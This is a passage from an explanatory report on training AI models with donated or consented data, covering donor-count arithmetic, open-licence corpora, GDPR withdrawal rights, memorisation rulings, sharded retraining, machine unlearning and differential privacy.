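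Some data cannot be divided this way. If one singer in a choir refuses, the producers cannot remove that voice from a room microphone's recording, so they must either ignore the refusal or delete everyone's performance. Relatives who share much of their DNA have a similar problem. In both cases one person's agreement exposes the others, so a collective decision is fairer than individual choice. The choirs would probably do best to require broad support for any new use and let a cautious minority block commercial uses, which is roughly what their licence achieves.

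### Copies, costs and customers

A licence binds the person who signs it, but it does not stop a third party from using a leaked copy. UK Biobank's contracts did not stop people from offering its data for sale. Te Hiku reduces this risk by keeping the recordings and letting outsiders use its tools through an interface. Someone could still breach the agreement by using the transcriptions to build a rival corpus, and Te Hiku would have to notice and sue. The choirs' licence does not restrict uses that the law allows without permission, so if copyright law lets a researcher train on the recordings, the singers' terms add no restrictions.

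Collective decisions also take time and skilled staff. The choirs needed a data steward, two law firms and several research partners for 15 groups of singers. A large citizens' assembly takes about 100 people 20 days each, or 2,000 days of members' time, and also needs paid experts and facilitators. Kyi and colleagues would reduce the number of assemblies by having each one decide on a purpose for using data rather than on a single company, and would hold some of them online. This would help, but many members would find "training generative AI" too vague a purpose to judge.

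Funding may be the hardest problem for data trusts and cooperatives. In *Mapping the landscape of data intermediaries*, a report by the European Commission's research centre, Micheli, Farrell and colleagues (2023) name the lack of a sustainable business model as one of the main obstacles for these and similar bodies. Another is that many people know little about data matters and have little interest in them. Delacroix and Lawrence expected this and suggested that governments could assign people to publicly funded default trusts, as some countries do with pensions, provided that leaving was easy. They also asked whether the public should pay trustees as it pays doctors. A default trust would have members from the start, but most would not have chosen it, so it could not supply their consent.

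The existing projects have depended on public money and grants rather than on developers. Te Hiku paid for its speech recognition research with money from a Māori treaty claim over 4G radio frequencies, according to Mahelona. The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak* reports that the government also funds Te Hiku's Papa Reo platform, a seven-year project to help smaller indigenous communities build their own language tools. Smaller projects have less support. Keegan, a university researcher with a Māori text-to-speech model, wants to make three tribes its guardians rather than release it publicly. A Wellington company has donated a year of hosting and computing power to run it.

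## Could donations supply enough data to train a model?

Donations could supply enough data for speech recognisers, disease forecasts and other specialised models, but not for a large general-purpose language model. Developers train the largest language models on tens of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and most people have little text to donate.

### The arithmetic of donated text

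Suppose a million people each donated 100,000 words, about the length of a novel. At about 1.33 tokens per word, they would supply 133 billion tokens. The Chinese company DeepSeek built a corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens for its V4 models, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The donations would equal about 0.4% of that corpus. Matching its size would take about 240 million donors, more than half the population of the EU.

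Some language models are trained on far less text than others. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model trained on 12.5 trillion tokens. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of 15 trillion for the first version of Apertus, a language model from Swiss public universities. *NorwAI's Large Language Models* (2026) describes a much smaller corpus of 88 billion tokens, mainly in Norwegian.

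| Corpus | Tokens | Donors needed at 100,000 words each |
|---|---|---|
| NorwAI | 88 billion | 665,000 |
| Motif 3 | 12.5 trillion | 94 million |
| Apertus 1.0 | 15 trillion | 113 million |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 32 trillion | 241 million |

A developer could reduce these numbers by training on the same text several times. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) repeated their best sources six times in a training run of a trillion tokens. If DeepSeek did that with donated text, it would need about 40 million donors. Each repetition helps less than the last, though, and 40 million is still 40 times the number of people who have contributed to Mozilla's Common Voice in eight years.

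A donated mailbox also contains what other people wrote to the donor. If that is half the text, a developer who wants only words whose writers consented needs twice as many donors. Matching the mixture of DeepSeek's corpus would take more donors too, because mathematics and program code are core parts of it and few people have much of either in their private messages.

Epoch AI, a research group, has estimated that language datasets grow 3.7-fold a year, which would soon put donors further behind. Growth may have slowed among the largest corpora with published sizes. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens in 2025, slightly more than DeepSeek used for V4 a year later.

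### Where smaller amounts are enough

A speech recognition model for one language usually needs about 1,000 hours of transcribed speech to work acceptably. English speakers on Common Voice have recorded an average of 2.3 minutes each, and at that rate it would take about 26,000 people to record 1,000 hours. Te Hiku Media's volunteers gave about seven minutes each, and at that rate around 8,000 people would be enough.

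A campaign can reach that scale quickly. Pashto has more than 60 million speakers, but Common Voice had only 1.5 hours of it in mid-2023. *From Scarcity to Scale* (Jahani, Dawodi and Baktash, 2026) reports that the Pashto collection had grown to 2,769 hours by the end of 2025, and that volunteers had checked 976 of them.

Health models can also be small. Delphi-2M, which forecasts illness, was trained on about 400,000 medical histories, and the epilepsy detector mentioned earlier was trained on 80 hours of brain recordings. A model that looks for one condition on one type of scan can often be trained on thousands of images, and finding radiologists to label them may be harder than finding patients to donate them.

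Developers need still less data to adapt an existing model. They usually pre-train a language model on a huge corpus and then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a small set of examples of the task. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned to draw conclusions from medical articles. The full training set had 10,046 prompts, of which 5,279 came from articles under permissive licences. The released model was fine-tuned on only those 5,279, because it is unsettled whether a model trained on the rest may carry an open licence.

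Translation can make a small dataset more useful. In *Multi-SFT* (2026), seven of nine models did better on multilingual tests when trained on a multilingual version of permissively licensed examples than on the English version. On English tests, seven of the nine did better with the English version, mostly by modest margins.

However, donated fine-tuning examples provide consented data only for the last stage of training. The medical model started as Qwen3-4B, which Alibaba had already pre-trained. Even if donors had supplied all 10,046 prompts, the medical model's training data as a whole would not be consented.

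Test sets are the easiest to fill with donations. The English test set in Common Voice contains 16,403 clips, about 24 hours of speech, which about 635 volunteers could record if each contributed the average amount. Developers use these clips to test a model, not to train it, so the recordings don't affect its parameters.

### Common Voice and the Mozilla Data Collective

Common Voice is the largest working example of a volunteer corpus for AI. Its scripted speech collection held 38,932 hours in 289 languages in December 2025, according to Mozilla Common Voice's *Release live* (2025). That is an average of 135 hours per language, well short of 1,000. The hours are spread very unevenly, with English and Pashto together accounting for about a sixth of the total.

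A volunteer reads a sentence aloud, and others listen and vote on whether the recording matches the text. According to the Digital Public Goods Alliance, which keeps a register of open projects, volunteers don't need an account, but children need a guardian. Like the choir singers, the volunteers know from the start that their recordings will train AI.

Mozilla Common Voice's growth depends on campaigns and is uneven. The December 2025 release added about 3,000 hours, but version 26.0 added only 598, according to its 2026 *Release live* notice. About a quarter of the scripted audio still needed checking.

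In October 2025 Mozilla moved the datasets to a new platform, the Mozilla Data Collective. According to a notice from the Mozilla Foundation, developers now have to create an account and accept the platform's terms before they can download anything. The recordings keep their copyright waiver, so it is odd that Mozilla forbids users to re-host or re-share the English dataset. The ban has to rely on the platform's terms, which bind only the people who accepted them.

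The platform also hosts datasets from other organisations, which set their own conditions and prices. The dataset's owner keeps the whole fee, and the developer pays the platform a further 5%, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Data Collective redefines how AI data Is created, shared* (2025). By May 2026, more than 190 organisations were sharing over 600 datasets, and owners could ask to approve each download, but payments had not yet begun (Mozilla Foundation, 2026).

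The Open Source Initiative's *Beyond Extraction* points out that these options suit groups that dislike full openness. Common Voice offers recordings in Dholuo, a Kenyan language, under the waiver, while a separate research team has published another set under the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License.

Speakers have less control over how their recordings are used than the organisation that uploads them. A speaker who would accept their recordings being used in a free dictionary app but not in a call-centre product depends on the organisation to refuse the call-centre use. If the organisation shared its fees with the speakers, the scheme would no longer be data altruism.

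### Chat logs in return for a free chatbot

Researchers built WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, by giving people free access to OpenAI's GPT models and asking for permission to publish what they typed. Users had to agree twice, according to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026). *WildChat* (2024) describes the first release, which had over a million conversations, and shows that the data were useful for fine-tuning chatbots.

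A later version is much larger but needs heavy cleaning. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) removes 677,000 conversations that came from just 3,099 internet addresses, leaving 2.5 million conversations from 1.8 million addresses. It also reports huge, irregular spikes in daily use and, for most purposes, excludes everything after August 2024. A free service with no login attracts automated traffic, and bots cannot give consent.

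LMSYS-Chat-1M, a similar collection from a website where people try out and compare chatbots, has a million conversations from up to 210,000 addresses, according to *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026).

WildChat's users agreed to share their conversations, but they were not altruistic donors in the DGA's sense, because they were rewarded with free access to a paid product. Their consent may also not have been entirely free. *AI Fiction in the Wild* suggests that some may have come from countries where ChatGPT is banned, or have had lower incomes. Refusing could have left them without access to ChatGPT. Others probably came because the service let them push the model towards explicit material.

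People also type things into a chatbot that they would not publish. *Trust No Bot* (2024), a study of personal disclosures in these logs, warns that the way WildChat collects data may encourage sensitive uses. The WildChat team removed identifying details, replaced internet addresses with codes and had lawyers review each release. These steps do less to protect a colleague whose email the user pasted in for a summary. The colleague never consented, and software that removes phone numbers may leave in the events the email describes.

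Much of each conversation is also the chatbot's own text. A strict developer might keep only the user's side, since it is unclear what licence can apply to the output of a model that learned from unlicensed text. Kandpal and colleagues avoided such output for this reason. The user's side alone would be much shorter and less useful for teaching a model how to answer.

### Open licences and the people in the text

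Openly licensed collections are far larger than anything donors have supplied. The Common Pile contains 7.6 terabytes of text from 30 sources, either in the public domain or under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it for any purpose. After removing poor-quality text and duplicates, Kandpal and colleagues had 1.8 terabytes left, or roughly 460 billion tokens. Matching that would take about 3.5 million donors giving 100,000 words each.

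Kandpal and colleagues' sources include patents, scientific papers, Wikipedia, British parliamentary debates, program code and millions of American court decisions. Most of these describe people. For example, a woman who sued her employer in 1985 appears in the judgment whether or not she agreed to be named, and the judgment is in the public domain because a judge wrote it. The researchers replaced email addresses, phone numbers and internet addresses with placeholders, but court decisions also contain names and the facts of each case.

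Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge that rights holders who chose an open licence did not necessarily have language models in mind, so even the writers may not have agreed to AI training. The licences are broad enough to cover it legally, since many allow use in formats not yet invented. A programmer who released code under such a licence in 2005 is in much the same position as a biobank volunteer who signed a broad consent form in 2006, except that no committee reviews what developers do with the code.

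The collectors also had to check whether each licence was genuine, because people sometimes republish copyrighted work under an open licence they had no right to grant. Kandpal and colleagues left out several well-known datasets, including transcripts from YouTube, because they could not trust the licence information. A corpus of consented data would have the same weakness if one organisation passed on another's donations, since a developer would have to trust consent records it could not check.

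Common Corpus, a comparable collection of 7.4 terabytes, covers more languages and therefore contains less English. *Common Corpus* (2025) breaks down its contents by licence and language. Kandpal and colleagues criticise the collection for not keeping full licence information for every document. They avoided this problem in their own collection by leaving out some material, which seems the better choice for anyone who wants to honour permissions later.

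### How well models trained on permitted text perform

Kandpal and colleagues tested their corpus by training Comma, a model with 7 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens of it. Comma averaged 54.7% across 11 standard benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and coding. Five earlier models of the same size and training length, all trained on unlicensed text, scored between 48.6% and 54.5%. Comma was notably better at exam-style questions and programming. It was worse at HellaSwag, a test of predicting how everyday situations continue, where it scored 62.6% against 76.2% for Meta's first Llama model.

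Qwen3, a slightly larger model, scored 71.3%. Alibaba trained it on 36 times as many tokens, so the comparison mixes the effects of permission and scale. Comma's training also repeated its sources several times to reach even one trillion tokens, and a second version of the model repeated some of them up to 16 times to reach two trillion. That version scored 57.4%, between Llama 2 at 55.8% and a DeepSeek model at 58.8%.

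Developers can get much more text by using whatever website owners have not forbidden. This is an opt-out, so it is weaker than a licence and a long way from consent. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) compares two small models that were identical except that one was trained without pages from sites that block AI crawlers. Respecting the blocks removed 8% of the tokens and made no real difference to general knowledge. The average score was 42.8% with the blocked pages removed and 42.5% with them included. Removing 1,158 news publishers as well gave a score of 42.6%.

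The performance gap appeared in specialised knowledge, especially medicine, where major publishers had blocked crawlers. The models had only 1.5 billion parameters, so the gap could be different in larger models. Fan and colleagues also found that copies of blocked articles survived on other sites, so the share of documents that matched a passage from the New York Times fell only from 0.35% to 0.27%. Individuals have even less protection, because a forum's owner decides whether to block crawlers, rather than the people who post there.

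The Apertus team applied such blocks retroactively, removing a site's pages from crawls as far back as 2013 if the site blocks AI crawlers now, according to *Apertus* (2025). Version 1.5, released in 2026, also leaves out material under restrictive licences. Xu and colleagues compared its base model, before fine-tuning, with others of similar size:

| Base model | Factual knowledge | Reasoning, maths and code | Multilingual |
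|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5, 8 billion parameters | 43.5% | 53.1% | 49.5% |
| OLMo 3, 7 billion | 42.6% | 54.8% | 40.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 42.1% | 45.5% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 60.1% | 71.9% | 48.3% |

Apertus performs about as well as OLMo 3, whose developers also publish their data, and better than Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024. It trails Qwen3.5 by a wide margin on knowledge and reasoning but beats it on the multilingual tests. After fine-tuning, it followed instructions better than any other model of its size in the comparison, including Qwen3.5.

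Even with 70 billion parameters, Apertus scored 47.3% on factual knowledge, against 67.7% for a Qwen3.5 model with 27 billion. Some of the difference probably comes from training methods and Alibaba's choice of data, and the comparison cannot separate these from the effect of Apertus's data restrictions. The controlled experiments suggest that using only permitted text lowers performance little when the amount of text is equal. This finding is of limited use for a consented corpus, because Apertus had 15 trillion tokens of text that nobody had forbidden, and donors have never supplied anything close to that.

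### What each donor costs

Donation removes what could be the largest cost, paying for the writing. Kandpal and colleagues cite an estimate that paying the writers of a typical pre-training corpus, even at low wages, would cost billions of dollars. The organisation collecting the data still has to recruit donors, record their consent, and check and clean what they give.

Speech is fairly cheap to check. Volunteers have approved 73% of the English clips in Common Voice and rejected 12%, and the rest are undecided. If two people listened to every clip, each usable hour would take about 2.7 hours of listening. At an assumed wage of €20 an hour, 1,000 usable hours would cost about €55,000, or €1.50 for each of the 36,000 speakers. Mozilla avoids this cost by relying on volunteer listeners, which has led to a queue of unchecked recordings.

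Common Voice also avoids most of the work of removing personal information. About 93% of its English sentences come from wikis, so volunteers reading them reveal little beyond their voices. Recordings in people's own words would be more realistic, but someone has to transcribe them and look for private details. About 40% of the audio in Mozilla's spontaneous speech collection is unchecked, and Mozilla held back the English part again in December 2025 because of quality problems.

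Donated writing is expensive to check. A person reading at 250 words a minute would need almost seven hours to check one donor's 100,000 words, which would cost about €133 at the same wage. For the 240 million donors in the DeepSeek example, the total would be €32 billion. A ten-minute spot check of each donation would cost €3.30 per donor, or €800 million in total. Software can do the first pass cheaply, but it is poor at recognising when the context of a message identifies an unnamed person, such as the donor's sister.

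Building the organisation costs money before any data is donated. The Mozilla Foundation had spent $5 million on the Data Collective by May 2026 and had committed up to $10 million. The amount spent equals $5 for each of Common Voice's million contributors, but it paid for a platform for hundreds of datasets and did not cover eight years of recording. Health data costs much more per donor when each donor needs an assessment visit, as at UK Biobank.

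### Which models donations could train

Donors alone could not supply enough text to train a general-purpose language model, but their writing could improve a model trained mainly on openly licensed text. Comma's weak HellaSwag score may reflect a shortage of everyday writing, since the Common Pile contains few blogs and little text about hobbies or sport. A million donors would supply 133 billion tokens, enlarging the filtered Common Pile by more than a quarter, and much of the new text would be everyday writing. The corpus would still include the court decisions, so only part of it would be consented data.

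A model for a small national language is more feasible. Matching NorwAI's corpus of 88 billion tokens would take donations from about one in eight Norwegians, which is a lot to ask. Its developers got text more quickly from the national library, broadcasters and newspapers, and in 2024 they removed social media text from the corpus and added more news. One agreement with a publisher can supply more text than thousands of donors, but without the consent of the people in the articles.

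Speech recognition is the strongest case for donations. Common Voice and Te Hiku have both shown that volunteers will record enough speech to train a model, and these volunteers are the people whose consent matters most. The main limit is the number of languages that have an organisation able to run a campaign and check the results.

Donations can also supply enough data to train medical models where a steward links donors' records and pays for the checks. This works better for forecasting common diseases than for detecting rare ones. A condition that affects one person in 50,000 would appear about ten times in a biobank the size of UK Biobank, so a developer would need donors from many countries or a patients' association that can reach people with the condition directly.

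A few hundred or a few thousand willing people can supply enough data for fine-tuning and testing, and an organisation as small as DATALOG could realistically recruit them. A city could ask residents to donate questions they have put to public offices, then use the questions to adapt a chatbot for those offices and test its answers. The residents' consent would cover only the data the city added, so the chatbot would be built entirely on consented data only if its base model was too.

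## What happens to a trained model when a donor withdraws?

In most cases the existing model stays in use unchanged. The steward stops giving out the donor's data, and the developer may leave it out of the next version. The GDPR can require more if the model contains the donor's personal data, but regulators have disagreed about when that is so. The surest way to remove a donor's influence is to retrain the model without their data. Methods that need less computation either require preparation before training starts or leave traces that researchers have recovered.

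### What withdrawal changes in law

Under Article 7(3) of the GDPR, people can withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting. Withdrawal does not make earlier use of the data unlawful, so if a developer trained a model with a donor's valid consent, that training remains lawful after the donor withdraws.

Article 17 then gives the donor a right to have the data erased, unless the developer has another legal ground for keeping them. Researchers can refuse if erasure would make a scientific study impossible or seriously impair it.

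Deleting a record from a training corpus is fairly simple if someone can find it. A developer whose records have no names may not know which one belongs to the donor. CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), guidance from the French data protection authority, does not require developers to keep identifying details just so that people can withdraw, if they knew this when they consented. A better arrangement is for the steward to keep the key that links names to code numbers, as UK Biobank does, and tell the developer which number to delete.

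If a trained model contains the donor's personal data, storing and running it after the donor withdraws is still a use of those data, and the developer needs a legal ground for it. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to it, and the donor has no right under that law to have it changed.

Some donors never gave GDPR consent. UK Biobank relies on a different legal ground, so its participants depend on its promise to let them leave and on the GDPR's right to object. A developer can refuse an objection if it has compelling reasons to continue using the data.

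Regulators can order a developer to delete a whole model, but mainly to remedy unlawful training. According to the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), they may order the erasure of part of a dataset or, where that is impossible, of the whole dataset or the model. The order must be proportionate, and regulators may consider whether the developer could retrain the model instead. A donor who withdrew after lawful training could not easily rely on this power, but would have a much better case if the developer still used their record to train the next version after that.

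### Does a model contain personal data?

*Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper from Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI), concludes that a large language model never stores personal data. Before training, software splits text into tokens, so the name Mia Müller becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". Training then adjusts numbers that represent how these fragments relate to each other. Because no fragment identifies anyone and the numbers reflect patterns across the whole corpus, the authority sees nothing in the model that relates to a particular person the way a library card number does.

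On this view, a donor can ask a chatbot's operator to correct or erase the system's inputs and outputs, but has no rights over the model. The HmbBfDI accepted that attackers had extracted training data from some models. It concluded that these attacks did not make the model personal data, because they took too much work and might be illegal.

The argument about fragments is weak, because any computer file consists of pieces that mean little alone. A text file stores "Mia Müller" as single letters, but it still contains her name. The question is whether someone can get the information back out. The argument about effort is better, but its strength depends on the model and on the attacks available at the time. One research team had extracted data with $200 worth of queries. The HmbBfDI replied that this price did not include the expertise needed or the work of comparing the results with nine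 terabytes of training data.

Five months later the EDPB took a different position. It considers that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if nobody designed the model to reveal them. A model is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract the data of any person in the corpus directly from the model or obtain them through queries, deliberately or by accident. Regulators have to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

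The EDPB says that whether a model is anonymous has to be assessed case by case. A model that anyone can download needs to withstand more kinds of attack than one that a few employees use internally. The developer has to document its tests, and a regulator that cannot confirm that the model is anonymous may find that the developer has broken the GDPR's accountability rule. Some models can never be anonymous, such as one fine-tuned on a person's recordings to imitate their voice. If that person withdrew, the natural remedy would be to delete the model, since it has no other purpose.

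Hamburg's commissioner abandoned the earlier view at a court hearing in Cologne in May 2025, according to *AI hot mess* by Pesch, a law professor. Pesch spoke to two people who were there, one involved on the side suing Meta and the other an independent observer. The change leaves the EDPB's approach as the best guide to what a European regulator would do.

### Whose data does a model retain?

CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) turns the EDPB's approach into a list of warning signs. A model is more likely to memorise personal data if the corpus contains names or exact dates, if some records are rare or repeated, if the model has many parameters relative to the amount of data, or if its purpose is to generate material that resembles the corpus.

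If there are such signs, the developer should attack its own model. One common test is a membership inference attack, in which the tester tries to work out whether a particular person's record was in the corpus. A quick test that finds nothing does not prove that the model is anonymous.

The CNIL gives the example of a model that predicts lung cancer from patients' addresses, medical histories and habits. Some parts of the region have few patients, so those patients' records stand out. An attacker might use the model's scores to find out whether one of them has cancer.

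Delphi-2M would need such tests too, because it learned from the ages at which people received their diagnoses and can generate invented life histories. A donor with three rare diseases would benefit more from erasure than one with a common history, but the developer would also lose more, because the corpus may contain few similar records.

Proving that a model has memorised one donor's record is difficult. The CNIL suggests that people exercising their rights over a language model send the developer the prompts that reveal their data. A Delphi-2M donor could enter their own diagnoses up to 2015 and see whether the model forecast the rest, but a correct forecast might reflect good prediction rather than memorisation. In *Models in the dark*, Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on correcting and erasing data in models and found no reliable way to identify everything a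 model has stored about one person. They warn that developers could use this difficulty as a loophole for refusing requests.

### What the copyright courts have decided

Courts have come closest to the question in copyright cases. GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over song lyrics. The Munich Regional Court accepted that training data can become embedded in a model's parameters and remain retrievable, according to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*. The lyrics the model produced were too long and complex to match by coincidence.

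GEMA won again in July 2026, against the AI music company Suno. The court decided that memorised works in a model on German servers are infringing copies, according to Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany*. That judgment is not final, and the OpenAI case is on appeal. The English High Court had reached the opposite result in Getty Images' claim against Stability AI, ruling that a model is not an "infringing copy", according to The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright*.

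The EU's Court of Justice may not resolve the disagreement soon. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026), in a Hungarian publisher's case against Google, advised the Court that training a language model involves copying protected works. But it also concluded that the case's questions about training are hypothetical and therefore inadmissible, so the Court could decide the case without answering them.

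The German rulings give donors limited help. They are evidence that a model can store a text, which contradicts the Hamburg paper. But popular lyrics appear on many websites, so a model is trained on them repeatedly, whereas a donor's medical history appears in the corpus once. The rulings do not show that a model stores everything it is trained on, and copyright does not depend on whether information relates to an identifiable person.

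A donor's withdrawal also matters to companies that use other people's models. Simmons & Simmons' *Do LLMs actually store data?* explains that, if someone can extract personal data from a model, the company deploying it may have to check whether the developer trained it lawfully. That would take considerable effort, but a record of donors' consents and withdrawals would make it easier.

### How UK Biobank handles withdrawal

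UK Biobank participants can leave in three ways. Under "no further contact", UK Biobank stops contacting the participant but keeps using their data and updating their health records. "No further access" also stops the updates, but researchers can still use what UK Biobank already holds. Under "no further use", UK Biobank destroys the samples it can find, stops supplying the data to researchers and keeps only what it needs for its audit records.

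About 10,000 participants have asked for "no further contact". A month after the attempted sale of data, 158 people had confirmed their withdrawal, and most of them chose "no further use".

UK Biobank tells researchers which withdrawn participants' code numbers to remove from later analyses, but it does not undo finished analyses. This is sensible for ordinary research because removing one person would barely change a published result.

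This rule fits a trained model less well, because the training is over but a doctor might use the model on new patients for years. The rule also depends on researchers deleting their own copies, and by April 2026 many institutions had not confirmed the deletions.

### Training again without the donor

To retrain a model fully, a developer removes the donor's record from the corpus, resets the parameters to their starting values and repeats the training. The new model cannot contain anything from the deleted record unless the same information appears elsewhere in the corpus.

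The cost of retraining depends on the size of the model. Delphi-2M is so small that its developers could retrain it cheaply. Retraining a large language model can occupy thousands of specialised chips for weeks. Lawyers disagree about whether one person can demand retraining. Some scholars whom Grasshoff and colleagues cite argue that Article 17 gives people a right to full retraining, because it is the only method with a proven guarantee. The CNIL allows developers to refuse when the cost is disproportionate.

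The CNIL illustrates the balance with two cases. A developer may in principle refuse a public figure's request to be removed from a language model that correctly describes their official duties. But the developer must in principle offer a remedy if an insurance model reveals how much a company paid to settle someone's claim. Donated health records are much closer to the insurance case.

Retraining also takes little compute when donors supplied only the fine-tuning data. The developer deletes the withdrawing donor's examples and fine-tunes the original base model again.

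A developer can retrain a model only if it still has the corpus. UK Biobank's contracts require institutions to delete their data after the project, and the CNIL does not require developers to keep a corpus in which they cannot search for individuals. A team that followed the rules could therefore be unable to retrain its model unless the steward gives it access to the data again. A hospital would also have to test a retrained diagnostic model before using it on patients, even if only one record had changed.

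### Sharded training

Sharded training reduces the work each withdrawal causes. Bourtoule and colleagues proposed the best-known version in 2019 under the name SISA, for "sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated". The developer divides the corpus into separate parts, called shards, and trains a sub-model on each. The system combines the sub-models' answers, for example by majority vote. If a donor withdraws, the developer retrains only the sub-model trained on their record.

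With 20 shards of equal size, one withdrawal requires about 5% of the original training. Several withdrawals may fall in the same shard. The expected number of shards affected by *K* random withdrawals from *S* shards is

*S* × (1 − (1 − 1/*S*)<sup>*K*</sup>).

If 10 donors withdraw from a dataset split into 20 shards, each shard has a probability of 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.60, of containing none of the withdrawn data. About 8 of the 20 shards should then need retraining, which takes about 40% as much computation as starting again. With 500 withdrawals, the probability that even one shard is unaffected is about one in seven billion, so the developer would almost certainly have to retrain everything.

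The saving from sharding disappears quickly at UK Biobank's scale. Delphi-2M's corpus contained about 80% of participants, so it probably included about 126 of the 158 people who confirmed their withdrawal. If the developers had used 20 shards and handled these requests together, there would be a 97% chance that all 20 needed retraining. Handling the requests one at a time would be worse, because 126 single-shard retrainings, each using 5% of the computation of a full one, would use more computation than six full retrainings.

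Slicing reduces the retraining further. The developer adds the data in each shard gradually and saves a copy of the sub-model after each stage. When a donor withdraws, training restarts from the last copy made before their record was added. If every stage trains on all the data added so far, this saves about a third of the work on average. A developer could also put the records of donors most likely to withdraw in the same shard, or add them last.

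In tests with a small number of deletions, Bourtoule and colleagues made retraining 4.63 times faster on shopping records and 2.45 times faster on pictures of house numbers. On a harder image-recognition task, retraining was only 1.36 times faster, with a small loss of accuracy. Each sub-model trains on much less data, which would matter for Delphi-2M because its accuracy rose with the number of records. With 20 shards, each sub-model would train on about 20,000 histories and might have no examples of some rare diseases. Sharding suits simple models trained on many examples, with few withdrawals.

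### Unlearning and how researchers have tested it

Approximate unlearning changes an existing model's parameters without retraining it from scratch. One simple method runs training in reverse on the donor's record, adjusting the parameters to make the model worse at predicting it. The developer usually continues ordinary training on other people's data at the same time, so that the model does not become worse at everything else.

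Machine unlearning takes far less computing than full retraining, but it does not guarantee that the donor's data are gone. Grasshoff and colleagues report that unlearned models usually perform worse than retrained ones, and that the loss in performance can grow exponentially as developers remove more data. The loss can also be greater for some groups of people than for others. There is no standard way to verify that unlearning has worked.

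Several teams have tried to recover information that models had supposedly unlearned. In late 2024, Deeb and Roger applied unlearning to a set of facts in language models, then retrained the models on some of those facts. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on the other facts. The information was still in the parameters, and unlearning had mainly made it harder to access.

At a 2025 machine-learning conference, Zhang and colleagues reported an even simpler way for unlearned knowledge to return. Developers often round a model's parameters to fewer digits so that it runs on cheaper computers. With unlearning methods designed to preserve the model's general abilities, models kept an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge before rounding and 83% after severe rounding. Unlearning had changed the parameters so slightly that rounding cancelled many of the changes. A company could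 therefore accidentally restore knowledge from a donor's data by making the model smaller.

Also in 2025, Che and colleagues reversed the effects of leading unlearning methods with at most 16 steps of further training. O'Brien and colleagues instead tested removing unwanted text before training. Their models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens about the removed subject, more than ten times better than methods applied after training.

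Most of these tests did not use donors' records. Che's and O'Brien's teams mainly studied dangerous knowledge, such as biology that could help someone make a weapon, which appears in many documents. An attacker can try to recover that knowledge by retraining the model on related textbooks, but no such textbooks exist for a particular donor's records. The results are therefore strong evidence that a model's refusal to answer does not prove deletion, but weaker evidence about how easily someone could recover one donor's medical history.

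Unlearning can expose the person who asked for it, because an attacker who can query the model before and after the change can compare its answers. Studies reviewed by Grasshoff and colleagues found that such comparisons made membership attacks more successful and, in some cases, let attackers reconstruct the deleted data with high confidence. This can happen even with exact methods, including retraining. Processing many withdrawals together would make it harder to link a change to a particular donor.

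A developer who cannot remove the data can filter the system's outputs. The CNIL recommends general filters that detect personal details, rather than a blacklist of people who have exercised their rights, because a blacklist can help an attacker work out who is on it. Filters help in an emergency, but the data stay in the model, and anyone who has the parameters can run the model without the filter.

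### Limiting each record's influence in advance

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change a model in the first place. The guarantee compares two corpora, *D* and *D′*, which are identical except that one contains an extra record. If *M* is the training process and *R* is any set of possible results, then

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *R*] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *R*] + δ.

The inequality must also hold with the two corpora swapped. The number ε (epsilon) limits how far the probabilities may differ, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceeding that limit. Smaller values give more protection. If ε is 2, for example, e<sup>ε</sup> is about 7.4, so a leak with a one-in-a-million chance without the donor's record would have a chance of at most about 7.4 in a million, plus δ, with it.

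During training, the developer's software calculates how each record would change the parameters and caps the size of that change. It sums the capped changes for a batch of records, then adds enough random noise to hide any single record's contribution. The noise makes the model less accurate, and developers need more computing power and larger batches to compensate.

Google used this method for VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model released in September 2025. Its guarantee has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10<sup>−10</sup>. When Google gave the model the first 50 tokens of passages from its training data, it found no sign that the model could reproduce the next 50. Google judged the model about as useful as ordinary models from about five years earlier, so the protection greatly reduced its ability.

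VaultGemma's privacy guarantee covers each sequence of 1,024 tokens, or about 770 words, rather than each person. A donor who gave 100,000 words would fill about 130 sequences. The standard way to extend the guarantee to a group of sequences multiplies ε by the size of the group, which here raises it from 2 to 260. An ε that large guarantees almost no protection. If many other people had written about the same donor, the model could also learn about the donor from their writing.

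Health data are easier to protect in this way because a donor usually has a single history. If Delphi-2M's developers capped each history's effect on the model, the guarantee would cover everything one donor contributed, but not what relatives' records might reveal about shared genes. The noise would probably hurt forecasts of rare diseases most, because there would be few histories to outweigh it.

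A model trained with a strong differential privacy guarantee would already be close to the model that training would have produced without the donor, so there would be little to delete. The EDPB and the CNIL both count differential privacy as evidence that a model may be anonymous, though neither treats it as conclusive. The guarantee also covers one record at a time, so it weakens when many donors leave.

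Differential privacy does not address every reason for withdrawing. A donor may withdraw because a drug company has bought the developer and they no longer want to help the developer. A model trained with differential privacy reveals almost nothing about that donor, but it still contains what the developer learned from thousands of donors, some of whom may also object to the sale.

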